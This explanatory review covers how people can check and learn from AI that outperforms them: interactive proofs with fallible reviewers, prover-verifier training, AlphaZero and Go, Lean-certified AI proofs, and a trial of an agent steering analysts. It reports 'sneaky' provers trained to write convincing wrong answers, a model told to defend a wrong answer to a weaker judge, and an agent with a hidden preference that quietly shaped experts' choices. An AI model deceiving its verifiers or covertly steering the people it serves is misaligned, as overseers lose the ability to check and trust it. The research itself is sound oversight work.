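Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man shows her the balls, hides them behind his back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. He then shows them again and asks her whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she can answer correctly every time. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. After ten right answers, he has strong evidence of a difference he can't see.

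Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. A verifier questions a prover who may be far more capable but can't be trusted, and the prover can't predict the questions. The proof must be complete, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim, except with some small probability. The friend's eloquence makes no difference, because the man counts only her answers to the coin tosses. In consultancy, by contrast, a persuasive AI can win the judge over without passing any test.

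The classical theory assumes a verifier who never makes a mistake. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues adapted it to a person who sometimes misreads a record and a language model that sometimes gives a useless answer.

### How the review works

Their main example is a conference timetable. An AI system has written it and claims that it has no conflicts, so every session suits its speakers and room, and nobody has to be in two places at once. Before questioning the AI, the organiser lists every requirement that the timetable has to meet. The review then follows these rules:

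1. The claim, the timetable and the records of who is available stay fixed. If the AI changes the timetable, a new review begins.
2. In each round, the organiser draws a requirement at random and asks the AI for the records that bear on it.
3. She compares those records with the originals and checks the requirement. If a speaker's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and his panel starts at 10:15, the check fails, whatever the AI says about it.
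4. If a check fails, she rejects the claim immediately.
5. Each check that passes adds to the evidence, and she accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold she chose in advance.
6. She has time and attention for a limited number of rounds. If they run out before she reaches the threshold, she rejects the claim.

She can also ask the AI to explain an entry, which may help her understand the timetable. Such questions use up rounds but add no evidence.

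### The two guarantees

Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and *c* the lowest chance that the organiser does a check correctly. To catch a false claim, she has to draw a requirement that exposes it and then do the check properly. The chance that a false claim passes a check as she really performs it is therefore at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by this number. If the organiser tolerates a probability δ of accepting a false claim, she sets the threshold at 1/δ. For a 5 percent risk, the threshold is 20.

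Zhang and colleagues prove that she will then accept a false claim with probability at most δ, however the AI answers. When the claim is false, each check either raises the evidence a little or sets it to zero and ends the review, and on average the evidence does not grow. A quantity that starts at 1, never falls below zero and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

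This guarantee needs several assumptions:

- The claim is definitely true or false.
- In every round, a false claim would pass a correctly done check with probability at most *q*, whatever the AI answers and whatever happened earlier.
- In every round, the organiser does the check correctly with probability at least *c*, however the AI presents its answer and however tired she is.
- She settles these figures in advance and keeps to the rules for accepting and rejecting.

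The AI doesn't have to be honest, and the rounds don't have to be independent of one another.

The guarantee for true claims does need an honest AI. Let *a* be the lowest chance that the AI gives a truthful answer with everything the organiser needs for the check. If *K* passed checks are enough to reach the threshold, she will accept a true claim with probability at least

(*ac*)^*K*

This holds if *a* and *c* are valid in every round, *K* rounds fit within her limit, and a good answer to a correctly done check never makes a true claim fail.

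### Fourteen checks of a timetable

Suppose any faulty timetable would break at least a fifth of its requirements. This might be reasonable if the only likely fault is a wrong time zone, which would shift the sessions of every overseas speaker. A faulty timetable then passes a random check at most 80 percent of the time. If the organiser makes no mistakes, each pass multiplies the evidence by 1.25, and she reaches the threshold of 20 on the fourteenth pass. A faulty timetable passes fourteen checks in a row with probability at most 0.8 to the 14th power, or about 4.4 percent.

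Her own mistakes change both guarantees. The table gives the worst case for 14 checks, assuming the AI always supplies the right records.

| Checks the organiser does correctly | Accepts a faulty timetable, at most | Accepts a sound timetable, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4% | 100% |
| 99% | 4.6% | 87% |
| 95% | 5.2% | 49% |
| 90% | 6.2% | 23% |

Occasional mistakes matter far more for sound timetables, because one wrongly failed check is enough to reject one. At 95 percent accuracy, she may reject half of the sound timetables.

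The organiser can also miss real faults. Suppose she never marks a good requirement as broken but overlooks half of the broken ones she draws. A faulty timetable then has a 90 percent chance of passing each check and a 23 percent chance of passing all 14. She would need 29 checks to bring the chance of it passing them all below 5 percent.

Each extra check makes both false and true claims more likely to fail, so a review must be long enough to reject most false claims but short enough to accept most true ones. If the organiser wants to accept at least 80 percent of sound timetables and at most 5 percent of faulty ones, she can use 14 to 22 checks, provided she does 99 percent of them correctly. If she does only 95 percent correctly, she needs at least 15 checks to meet the target for faulty timetables and at most four to meet the target for sound ones, so no number of checks is guaranteed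 to meet both. She has to do about 98.5 percent of checks correctly to meet both targets.

### One fault among a hundred

Everything so far depends on a faulty timetable having many broken requirements. Zhang and colleagues also consider a conference of ten sessions with 100 requirements, ten about availability and 90 about possible clashes between pairs of sessions. If only one requirement is broken, 14 random checks will miss it 87 percent of the time. Even an organiser who makes no mistakes would need 299 random checks to bring the risk of missing it below 5 percent, because she keeps drawing requirements she has already checked. Going through all 100 once would be much quicker.

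If the organiser does 90 percent of checks correctly, the number rises to 332, and a sound timetable would have practically no chance of passing them all. The number rises to 1,663 if she also draws at random in only a fifth of the rounds and uses the rest to follow up whatever looks suspicious in the conversation. Following up suspicions may well be a good way to find faults, but nobody can predict how often it will work, so it adds nothing to the guarantee.

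Passing 14 checks directly establishes that the timetable probably breaks fewer than one requirement in five. The organiser can conclude that it has no conflicts only if she already has reason to think that faults never occur alone. Similarly, if the reservoir plan copes with 14 storms drawn at random from a long list, the official can be reasonably confident that it wouldn't flood the town in a fifth of the listed storms, but she can't rule out that it fails only when the rain comes from the east.

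### Questions that reach every part at once

Some interactive proofs can catch a single fault because each question depends on the whole argument. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a test for matrix multiplication that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two 20-by-20 matrices to get a third takes 15,600 arithmetic operations. Testing an answer takes about 2,300. The verifier tosses a coin for each of the answer's 20 columns, adds up the chosen columns, and checks the totals against those calculated from the original two matrices.

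If even one number in the answer is wrong, the test will catch it at least half the time. Including the column with the wrong number changes the discrepancy in one of the totals by the size of the error, so that discrepancy can't be zero both with and without the column. Five tests in a row therefore have at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing a wrong answer, if the verifier makes no mistakes.

Such small checks can be safer than one large check that would be conclusive if done perfectly. Zhang and colleagues compare five of these checks with doing the whole multiplication, for the same total effort. They want to accept at most 5 percent of wrong answers and at least 90 percent of right ones.

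| Method | Accepts a wrong answer, at most | Accepts a right answer, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the whole multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five small tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five tests meet both targets. Four would accept too many wrong answers, and six would reject too many right ones. But the comparison depends on assumed figures for how reliably people do each task. If the whole multiplication were half as mentally demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it would also meet both targets, and would accept more right answers than the small tests would. Splitting a check helps only if the pieces become easy enough to make up for the reduced effort available for each and the extra chances to make a mistake.

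Human judgements rarely have the structure that makes the matrix test work. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) want to use only one AI, because debate assumes two equally capable systems, one of them truthful. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a single prover can convince a verifier of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE, the same large class that debate covers, but they point out that his result is about exact calculations and doesn't carry over to a task that has to consult a person or a database along the way. If the conclusion depends on every one of a thousand human judgements being right, the verifier has to check them all.

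Chen and colleagues prove that spot checks can work when the conclusion would stay the same even if a small share of the judgements were wrong. In one of their protocols, if up to 5 percent could be wrong without changing the result, the number of judgements to check is proportional to 1/0.05, or 20, regardless of the total. They consider this tolerance for error a natural condition, since people make mistakes anyway and a conclusion that one mistake could overturn wouldn't mean much.

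Whether a few errors matter in the reservoir plan depends on the question. An estimate of the total water stored by the end of the season might combine thousands of readings, and a few bad ones would hardly change it. But the plan is unsafe if the instructions on just two of its pages would flood the town, even if the rest is sound.

### What someone has to supply

The guarantees are only as reliable as the figures used to calculate them. In the timetable and matrix examples, *q* follows from the structure of the task, but *c* depends on people. A success rate averaged over many reviewers isn't enough, because *c* has to hold in every round against an AI that may be trying to confuse the reviewer. Such an AI could give accurate answers but lay them out in a way that makes the reviewer more likely to make mistakes.

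The guarantees also cover only the claim as written. A bad timetable can pass every check if the organiser's list leaves out a requirement or the records give the wrong times. The official could use this kind of review, with a simulation she can rerun, to test whether water at the hospital stays below a certain level in each storm on a list. She couldn't use it to decide whether to flood twelve farmhouses to spare a city, because there is no record to compare the answer with.

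The 4.4 percent is the chance that the organiser accepts a given faulty timetable, not the chance that a timetable she has accepted is faulty. If nine in ten of the AI's timetables were faulty, and she did 99 percent of checks correctly, about a third of the ones she accepted would be faulty. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If the AI submitted 20 faulty versions, each with an independent 4.4 percent chance of being accepted, the chance that she would accept at least one is about 59 percent.

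Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one language model questioned another, mostly from *Trust but Verify* (2026), and did not test any of this on people. On 198 GPQA questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 101 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 151 right answers without a revision, and only 7 of its 47 wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 24 of 96 right answers and 134 of 417 wrong ones, so its approval was no sign that an answer was right. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the same questions. Gemini accepted 158 of 215 right answers and 110 of 298 wrong ones.

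In another test, the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer and said that a smaller model would judge it. That model, Haiku, accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 cases. This is fairly encouraging, but the simulations don't test the guarantees, because the questioning models chose their own challenges and used no threshold.

### Training AI systems to give checkable answers

Another way to help the verifier is to train the AI to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems. They used a large model as the prover and a much smaller one, with about a thousandth of the training computation, as the verifier. Each round of training had two stages:

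1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using the prover's solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned reward for right solutions that the verifier found convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing.

The sneaky solutions then went into the verifier's training for the next round, so the same trick was less likely to work again. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution multiplied 3 by 5 instead of by 3 to get Shawna's age, then did the remaining step correctly and got 75 for the father's age instead of 45.

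Kirchner and colleagues compared this with training the prover only to get the right answer. The prover became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging solutions from before this training.

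In the main human test, 75 raters made almost 16,000 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. As the prover-verifier training went on, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were right much more often than the original model's, and raters could judge them about as well.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. Raters seemed to get worse at spotting the errors over successive rounds, which suggests that tricks learned against a small model also work on people. But this comes from a pilot with ten raters who saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may have done worse because they were tired.

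Training the prover to write checkable solutions raised its accuracy only about half as much as training it for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60 and 80 percent, respectively. They propose having one model solve the problem and training a second to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. In their test with small models, the rewritten solutions were right 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.0 percent for the originals and 22.3 percent for a model trained in the older way. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

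Both methods need training problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on such problems in many subjects would also write checkable answers to questions whose answers nobody knows, but they tested only school maths.

Later tests with people concern how AI systems present their reasoning when they have not had this kind of training. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) had 19 students judge answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw the AI's reasoning. The difference is small, but there was no sign that the reasoning helped. Using AI models as raters, Zhu and colleagues also found that reasoning from more accurate models tended to be less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because those models'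 errors were harder to catch.

An argument's layout may affect how well people can check it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 students short maths solutions, either as plain text or in three interactive formats that let students move through the steps and marked the same quantity in matching colours. Students judged 73.5 percent of the plain-text solutions correctly, and between 80.6 and 85.6 percent of the interactive ones, depending on the format. They found the exact faulty step in 85.2 percent of cases with the best format and 66.1 percent with plain text. Nine in ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every one wrong would have scored 90 percent, and the experiment provides little evidence of how often people would reject sound work.

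Even the best of these scores is well below the 98.5 percent reliability that the timetable example required. Each solution had four to seven steps, and people are presumably more reliable when they check only one step. But these students were looking for errors that researchers had planted in school maths, with no time limit and no AI trying to mislead them.

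## Learning ideas people could not have found themselves

An organiser who runs fourteen random checks on a timetable learns whether to trust it, but she is no better prepared to judge the next one. Most experiments with human judges measure assistance by whether people reach the right verdict on the question in front of them. An assistant would be more valuable if it also taught people something new that they could use in later decisions. This might help them understand some of the arguments that Critch and Krueger thought people couldn't fully reason about.

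Suppose the reservoir planner holds back water every March, which none of the authority's engineers would have done. With help, the official might achieve any of four things:

- She accepts the result. Simulations show that holding back the water is safe, so she approves it without knowing why it works.
- She follows the argument. The assistant shows her that snow in the northern hills now melts in March instead of May, so the reservoirs have to catch the water earlier, and she can check each step.
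- She uses the idea on a new case. When another authority shows her its plan, she asks whether it allows for early snowmelt.
- She finds such ideas alone. Reading the gauge records a year later, she notices a different pattern that nobody has pointed out to her.

People can do one of these without the others. For instance, a chess player may use an idea well without being able to argue for it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

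The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any person by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas inside AlphaZero that were new to people and teach them to top players.

They assumed that each idea corresponds to a direction in the long list of numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes for a position. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers compared the chosen continuation with inferior ones, and looked for a direction *v* that could explain the choice. At each step, it had to satisfy

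*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

where *z*⁺ is the network's list of numbers for a position in the chosen continuation and *z*⁻ is the list for a position in an inferior one. In other words, the chosen continuation always had to contain at least as much of the idea. (For ideas about what to avoid, they reversed the inequality.) Many directions can meet this condition, so they took the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to involve only a few of the network's numbers.

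To find advanced ideas, they used only positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the results in two ways:

- An idea had to be teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the idea, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They compared this with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
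- An idea had to be new. They collected the network's numbers for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept an idea only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games. This removed another 27.1 percent of those left.

The four participants were grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles per idea, for three or four ideas. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages and the number of puzzles.

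| Grandmaster | Right before studying | Right on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black into chasing it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king, so in one continuation it was worth White giving up the queen. Strong players already knew how to provoke a weakness like this, but the planned queen sacrifice may have been new. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the idea before studying it and two of four afterwards.

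Another idea was to give up material for space and active pieces. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying this idea, but missed the one in a new puzzle afterwards.

These results are encouraging but weak. The four players together went from 13 right answers out of 52 to 24, and one of them accounts for nearly half of that gain. All four improved, but that would happen one time in sixteen if each player were equally likely to get better or worse. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier.

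More importantly, the study had no control group. The grandmasters may have learned to expect surprising moves from AlphaZero in general, rather than learning the particular ideas in the puzzles. Schut and colleagues tested for this with the earlier version of AlphaZero by also training it on random positions, but they didn't do the same with people. However, the scores may understate what the grandmasters learned, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

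If the effect is real, an assistant could teach by example when nobody can put an AI system's reasons into words. But Schut and colleagues were free to keep only the ideas that were easiest to teach. The official needs to understand whichever idea the plan's safety depends on, and a filter like theirs might discard it.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go provides much more data on whether people learn from a superhuman program, but not from an experiment. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice.

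The quality of human play in Go changed little for 66 years. It then improved sharply after AlphaGo beat a world champion in March 2016 and other superhuman programs appeared over the following year. Players also began to leave familiar sequences of moves earlier in the game.

Players' new moves became much better after the superhuman programs appeared. Shin and colleagues called a move novel if it was the first in its game to create a sequence not found in any earlier game in the data. Before the programs, a novel move reduced the player's winning chances by about 0.6 percentage points more than other moves did, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the difference was only about 0.1 points, even though the other moves had improved too.

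Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues looked for signs of this in several ways:

- About 60 percent of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice. The quality of these moves also rose.
- By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence that was new to the data, so players could hardly have memorised what to do next. Moves 21 to 50 improved anyway.
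- When an opponent first departed from KataGo's choices, a memorised sequence would no longer help. Players' replies improved here too.
- The researchers added 600,000 moves from games that the AI had played against itself, and treated them as older than AlphaGo. If people had been copying such games, fewer of their moves should now have counted as novel, but the trend hardly changed.

There is good evidence that players learned something they could use in new positions without help, since they can't consult a program during a professional game. Some may also have become better at finding new ideas themselves, because novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice also came earlier than before.

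It is less clear that they learned the reasons behind the programs' moves. A player could get a feel for which shapes on the board are strong without knowing why, and would still pass all of these tests. Nobody asked the players to explain their moves. Shin and colleagues conclude only that memorising can't be the whole explanation, and they leave open whether playing more novel moves caused the improvement. The study also didn't compare professionals who trained with AI with any who didn't, though after 66 years of almost no improvement it is hard to think of another cause that fits the timing.

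### Proofs that are certified before anyone understands them

In mathematics, people can now be very confident in a result before anyone has followed its proof, because the program Lean can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. The referees of the Kepler proof had to rely on their own reading, but referees don't need to check the steps of a proof that has passed Lean.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. If a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question after looking at its input *T* times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* in the input bits. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial varies appreciably, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it, however many bits there are. If this is true, an ordinary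 computer can read that bit, look for the next influential one, and stop when the remaining bits barely matter. It would therefore not need exponentially more looks than the quantum computer, at least on most inputs.

Many readers could follow that last argument, which shows why the conjecture matters, but proving the conjecture was far harder. The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved it with a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day, and the proof passed a check in Lean, a proof checker. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August then read the proof, sent comments and began writing a shorter account for other experts.

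In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) accepted the proof before he understood it, because it had a Lean certificate and experts had gone through it and understood it. So even someone who helped pose the question could know the answer before knowing why it was true.

People don't always understand new results quickly. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. Aaronson wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet.

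The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, had worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture. She found the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". When she asked Astra, OpenAI's model, what one component of the proof was meant to guarantee, it assembled an answer from claims scattered through the paper. Here an expert used one AI to help her judge another AI's argument. This was only one person's first evening with a proof, but it suggests how an assistant can help someone follow an argument as well as accept its conclusion.

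Lean can certify that a proof is correct, but people still have to check that it proves what they wanted to know. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports complete Lean certificates for 42 percent of the 372 results. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The official would have to make the same check if a computer certified that her plan met a formal definition of safety, because the definition might leave out the hospital.

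Some mathematicians recognised ideas in the new proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric object with one from another branch of mathematics. Sauer found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Someone who already knows a technique can learn from such a proof that the technique works on problems where they hadn't thought to try it.

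In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, argued that understanding is what matters. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major open problems. They describe solving problems as a tool and a proxy for conceptual understanding, according to *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. Mathematicians usually spend years explaining, discussing and simplifying a new result before students can learn it, and the medallists warn that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could damage the conditions in which new ideas grow.

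One reply is that no individual has ever understood all of mathematics. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points to the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof took decades and fills thousands of pages. Nguyen expects that groups of mathematicians may have to interpret AI proofs together, and doesn't think this is necessarily a flaw.

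A Lean certificate is better evidence of whether a statement is true than most people's understanding of it. But people need to understand an idea when they want to do more with it than know whether it is true. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could use them for "all sorts of new things". People also need understanding when nobody can state the question formally enough to certify an answer, as is the case for much of the official's plan.

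### A test of what people keep

To find out whether an assistant has taught people anything, experimenters have to take it away and give them new questions. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out a way to do this for people judging whether claims are true. After a first test without AI, chance assigns each person to one of four kinds of practice:

- the AI gives its verdict and explanation before the person judges the claim;
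- the AI shows evidence, and the person has to make a first judgement before seeing the verdict and explanation;
- the person checks similar claims without AI;
- the person spends the same time on something unrelated.

One to two weeks later, everyone judges claims they haven't seen before, without AI. Some claims resemble those in the practice, while others come from a different subject but call for the same strategy. The measure of learning is

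later accuracy after practice with AI − later accuracy after another activity

A second measure shows what the AI contributes while people have it. Soon after the practice, those who used AI judge another set of new claims, and chance determines whether they have it for each claim. The measure is

accuracy with AI − accuracy without AI

Trattner gives an invented example in which people later score 70 percent after practising with AI, 70 percent after practising without it and 60 percent after the unrelated activity. Having the AI available raises their accuracy by 20 points. They have learned something from practising with AI, but no more than they would have without it, and most of the benefit disappears when the AI is no longer available. Trattner calls this "verification on loan" relative to ordinary practice. If people who had used AI scored lower than those who practised without it,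 they would have learned less, which isn't the same as losing a skill.

Nobody has yet run the whole protocol. Trattner reports part of a study in which 552 American adults practised on ten health claims, and 474 returned after about eight days to judge sixteen new ones with evidence but no AI answer. Those who had seen the evidence first during practice did no better than those who had seen the AI's answer first, and the estimate slightly favoured the answer-first group (*p* = 0.052). The study had no group that skipped practice, so it can't show whether anyone learned anything from it.

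It also shows how easily such tests can go wrong. Right after the practice, people scored 19 to 28 points higher with AI than without it, depending on their group. But they always had the AI for the first four claims and never for the last four, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the difference.

Earlier results are mixed on whether AI help improves people's later judgment without it. Trattner cites a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which talking to an AI helped people judge claims at the time, but their accuracy before each session's help didn't detectably improve. In a 2025 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on recommending exercises, people did better on their own immediately afterwards if the AI had contrasted its choice with one they were likely to make than if it had explained only its own choice.

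The chess study could have used a similar design. Some grandmasters could have studied puzzles based on AlphaZero's new ideas while others spent the same time on ordinary puzzles, and all of them could have tried new puzzles a week later.

### Experts with clear feedback

The chess players, Go professionals and mathematicians already knew most of what they needed to learn the new ideas. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters partly because AlphaZero's ideas might be just beyond what such players could work out alone. The four researchers who read the Aaronson-Ambainis proof had been working on the same problem months earlier. Even so, one grandmaster improved by only one puzzle, and Moshkovitz struggled with a proof in the area she knew best.

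Decisions about policy or safety rarely have experts comparable to chess grandmasters. Whether to approve the reservoir plan depends on hydrology, engineering, farming, law and how to weigh one town's safety against another's, and no one is an expert in all of these. An idea about soil that is just beyond what a geologist knows may be far beyond what the official knows.

These learners could also find out quickly whether they had understood. A chess or Go player can try an idea against a program dozens of times in an afternoon, and a mathematician can have Lean check a step. Players can reasonably treat AlphaZero's move as the right answer because AlphaZero wins its games.

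The official approves one plan a year, and the weather may make it hard to tell whether the plan was good. If she rejects it, she won't learn how well it would have worked. She could compare her judgements with the planner's, but the planner has no long record of preventing rare floods to justify treating its judgements as correct. Deciding whether a new AI system is safe to deploy can be similar, because the most serious failures may be rare or take a long time to appear.

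Practice could supply some of the missing feedback. The authority's engineers could prepare old plans with known faults, along with records of the storms that exposed them. The official could work through some of these with the assistant and then judge others without it. This might teach her to recognise dangerous combinations of releases, though not whether to flood twelve farmhouses to spare a city. She would have to start long before the new plan arrived, because she has only two weeks for the plan and Trattner suggests waiting one to two weeks just between the practice and the test.

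## When assistance steers the judgement it is meant to improve

Practice on old plans can't teach the official to make choices that have no right answer. She could measure flood risk by the number of people in danger or the number of homes lost. She could judge the plan against last year's releases or against what her own engineers would do this year. Competent people disagree about such choices, and an assistant that favours one option can settle them for her even if it makes no mistakes.

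### An agent with a coin-flip preference

Anthropic published a randomised trial of this, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in October 2026. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what difference something made, to evaluate an invented farming cooperative's programme of subsidised advice for farms that wanted it. The cooperative's board would consider the programme worthwhile if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 percent. The analysts worked with the coding agent Claude Code for around an hour, then recommended either extending the programme to every farm or ending it.

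They had to make four decisions along the way, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them along with the final recommendation:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between them | Compare how much they changed over time |
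| Which farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Extend the programme | End it |

The choice of measure can decide the result. Suppose the advice raises yield per hectare by 5 percent, which is enough for the board, but farms spend 4 percent more to get it. Yield per dollar spent then rises by only about 1 percent, which is not enough.

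For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that anyone had given the agent a preference.

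Participants chose the agent's option in 86 percent of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. They were therefore about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy if the agent favoured it, but this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). The agent may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate contradicted, but the evidence for that is weaker still (*p* = 0.110).

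By then, though, the agent had already influenced the estimates behind the recommendations. Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82 percent of the recommendations just from how the four earlier coins had landed, compared with 61 percent by always guessing the more common recommendation. This was an exploratory analysis of only 50 people, so the exact figure is uncertain.

The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Late registration leaves some room to choose tests that suit the early results, but this hardly matters for a 72-point effect, which is too large to depend on the choice of test.

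Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent at all. Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident as everyone else.

The trial probably overstates how strongly an ordinary agent influences people, because the researchers assigned this one preferences. It also used a single task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the statistics but not the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. Still, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably protected people from the agent's influence. Ordinary agents also favour some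 options without being told to. When the researchers assigned the agent no preferences, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs.

### The analysts who worked alone

Another 11 analysts did the task without the agent. IT之家 reports serious errors of method or coding in 55 percent of their analyses (roughly 6 out of 11), compared with 6 percent of those done with the agent (roughly 3 out of 50). Analysts working alone also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65.

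People weren't randomly assigned to work alone, so those who did may have been less skilled or less motivated to begin with. But the gap is too large to dismiss as luck, and a good coding agent plausibly prevents coding mistakes. If a cooperative banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence, their analyses might be more independent but also wrong more often.

The agent's help with errors can make its influence harder to notice. KIberblick points out that reviewers who look only for mistakes won't notice when a decision has been steered, because the decision contains none. Turner worries that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgement calls its author barely considered.

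### Deference or reasonable persuasion

One could argue that the analysts did nothing wrong. They heard an honest argument for a defensible option and accepted it, as people do with a knowledgeable colleague. In 77 percent of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position, so many analysts probably had no opinion until the agent gave them one. If two options are equally good, choosing the one somebody has just explained is a sensible way to save time.

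But the analysts weren't comparing the two options. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the alternative, and in 39 percent of the decisions the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even among those who had taken a position, 60 percent switched when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. Some may have switched because they heard a good argument, but a coin flip determined which analysts heard it.

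Two defensible options can also differ in ways that matter to the person responsible. Whether to measure yield by land or by cost depends on whether the cooperative is short of land or money, and the board may have a firm view on that. The official makes the same kind of choice when she decides whether each village or each resident should count equally, and she, not her assistant, has the authority to make it.

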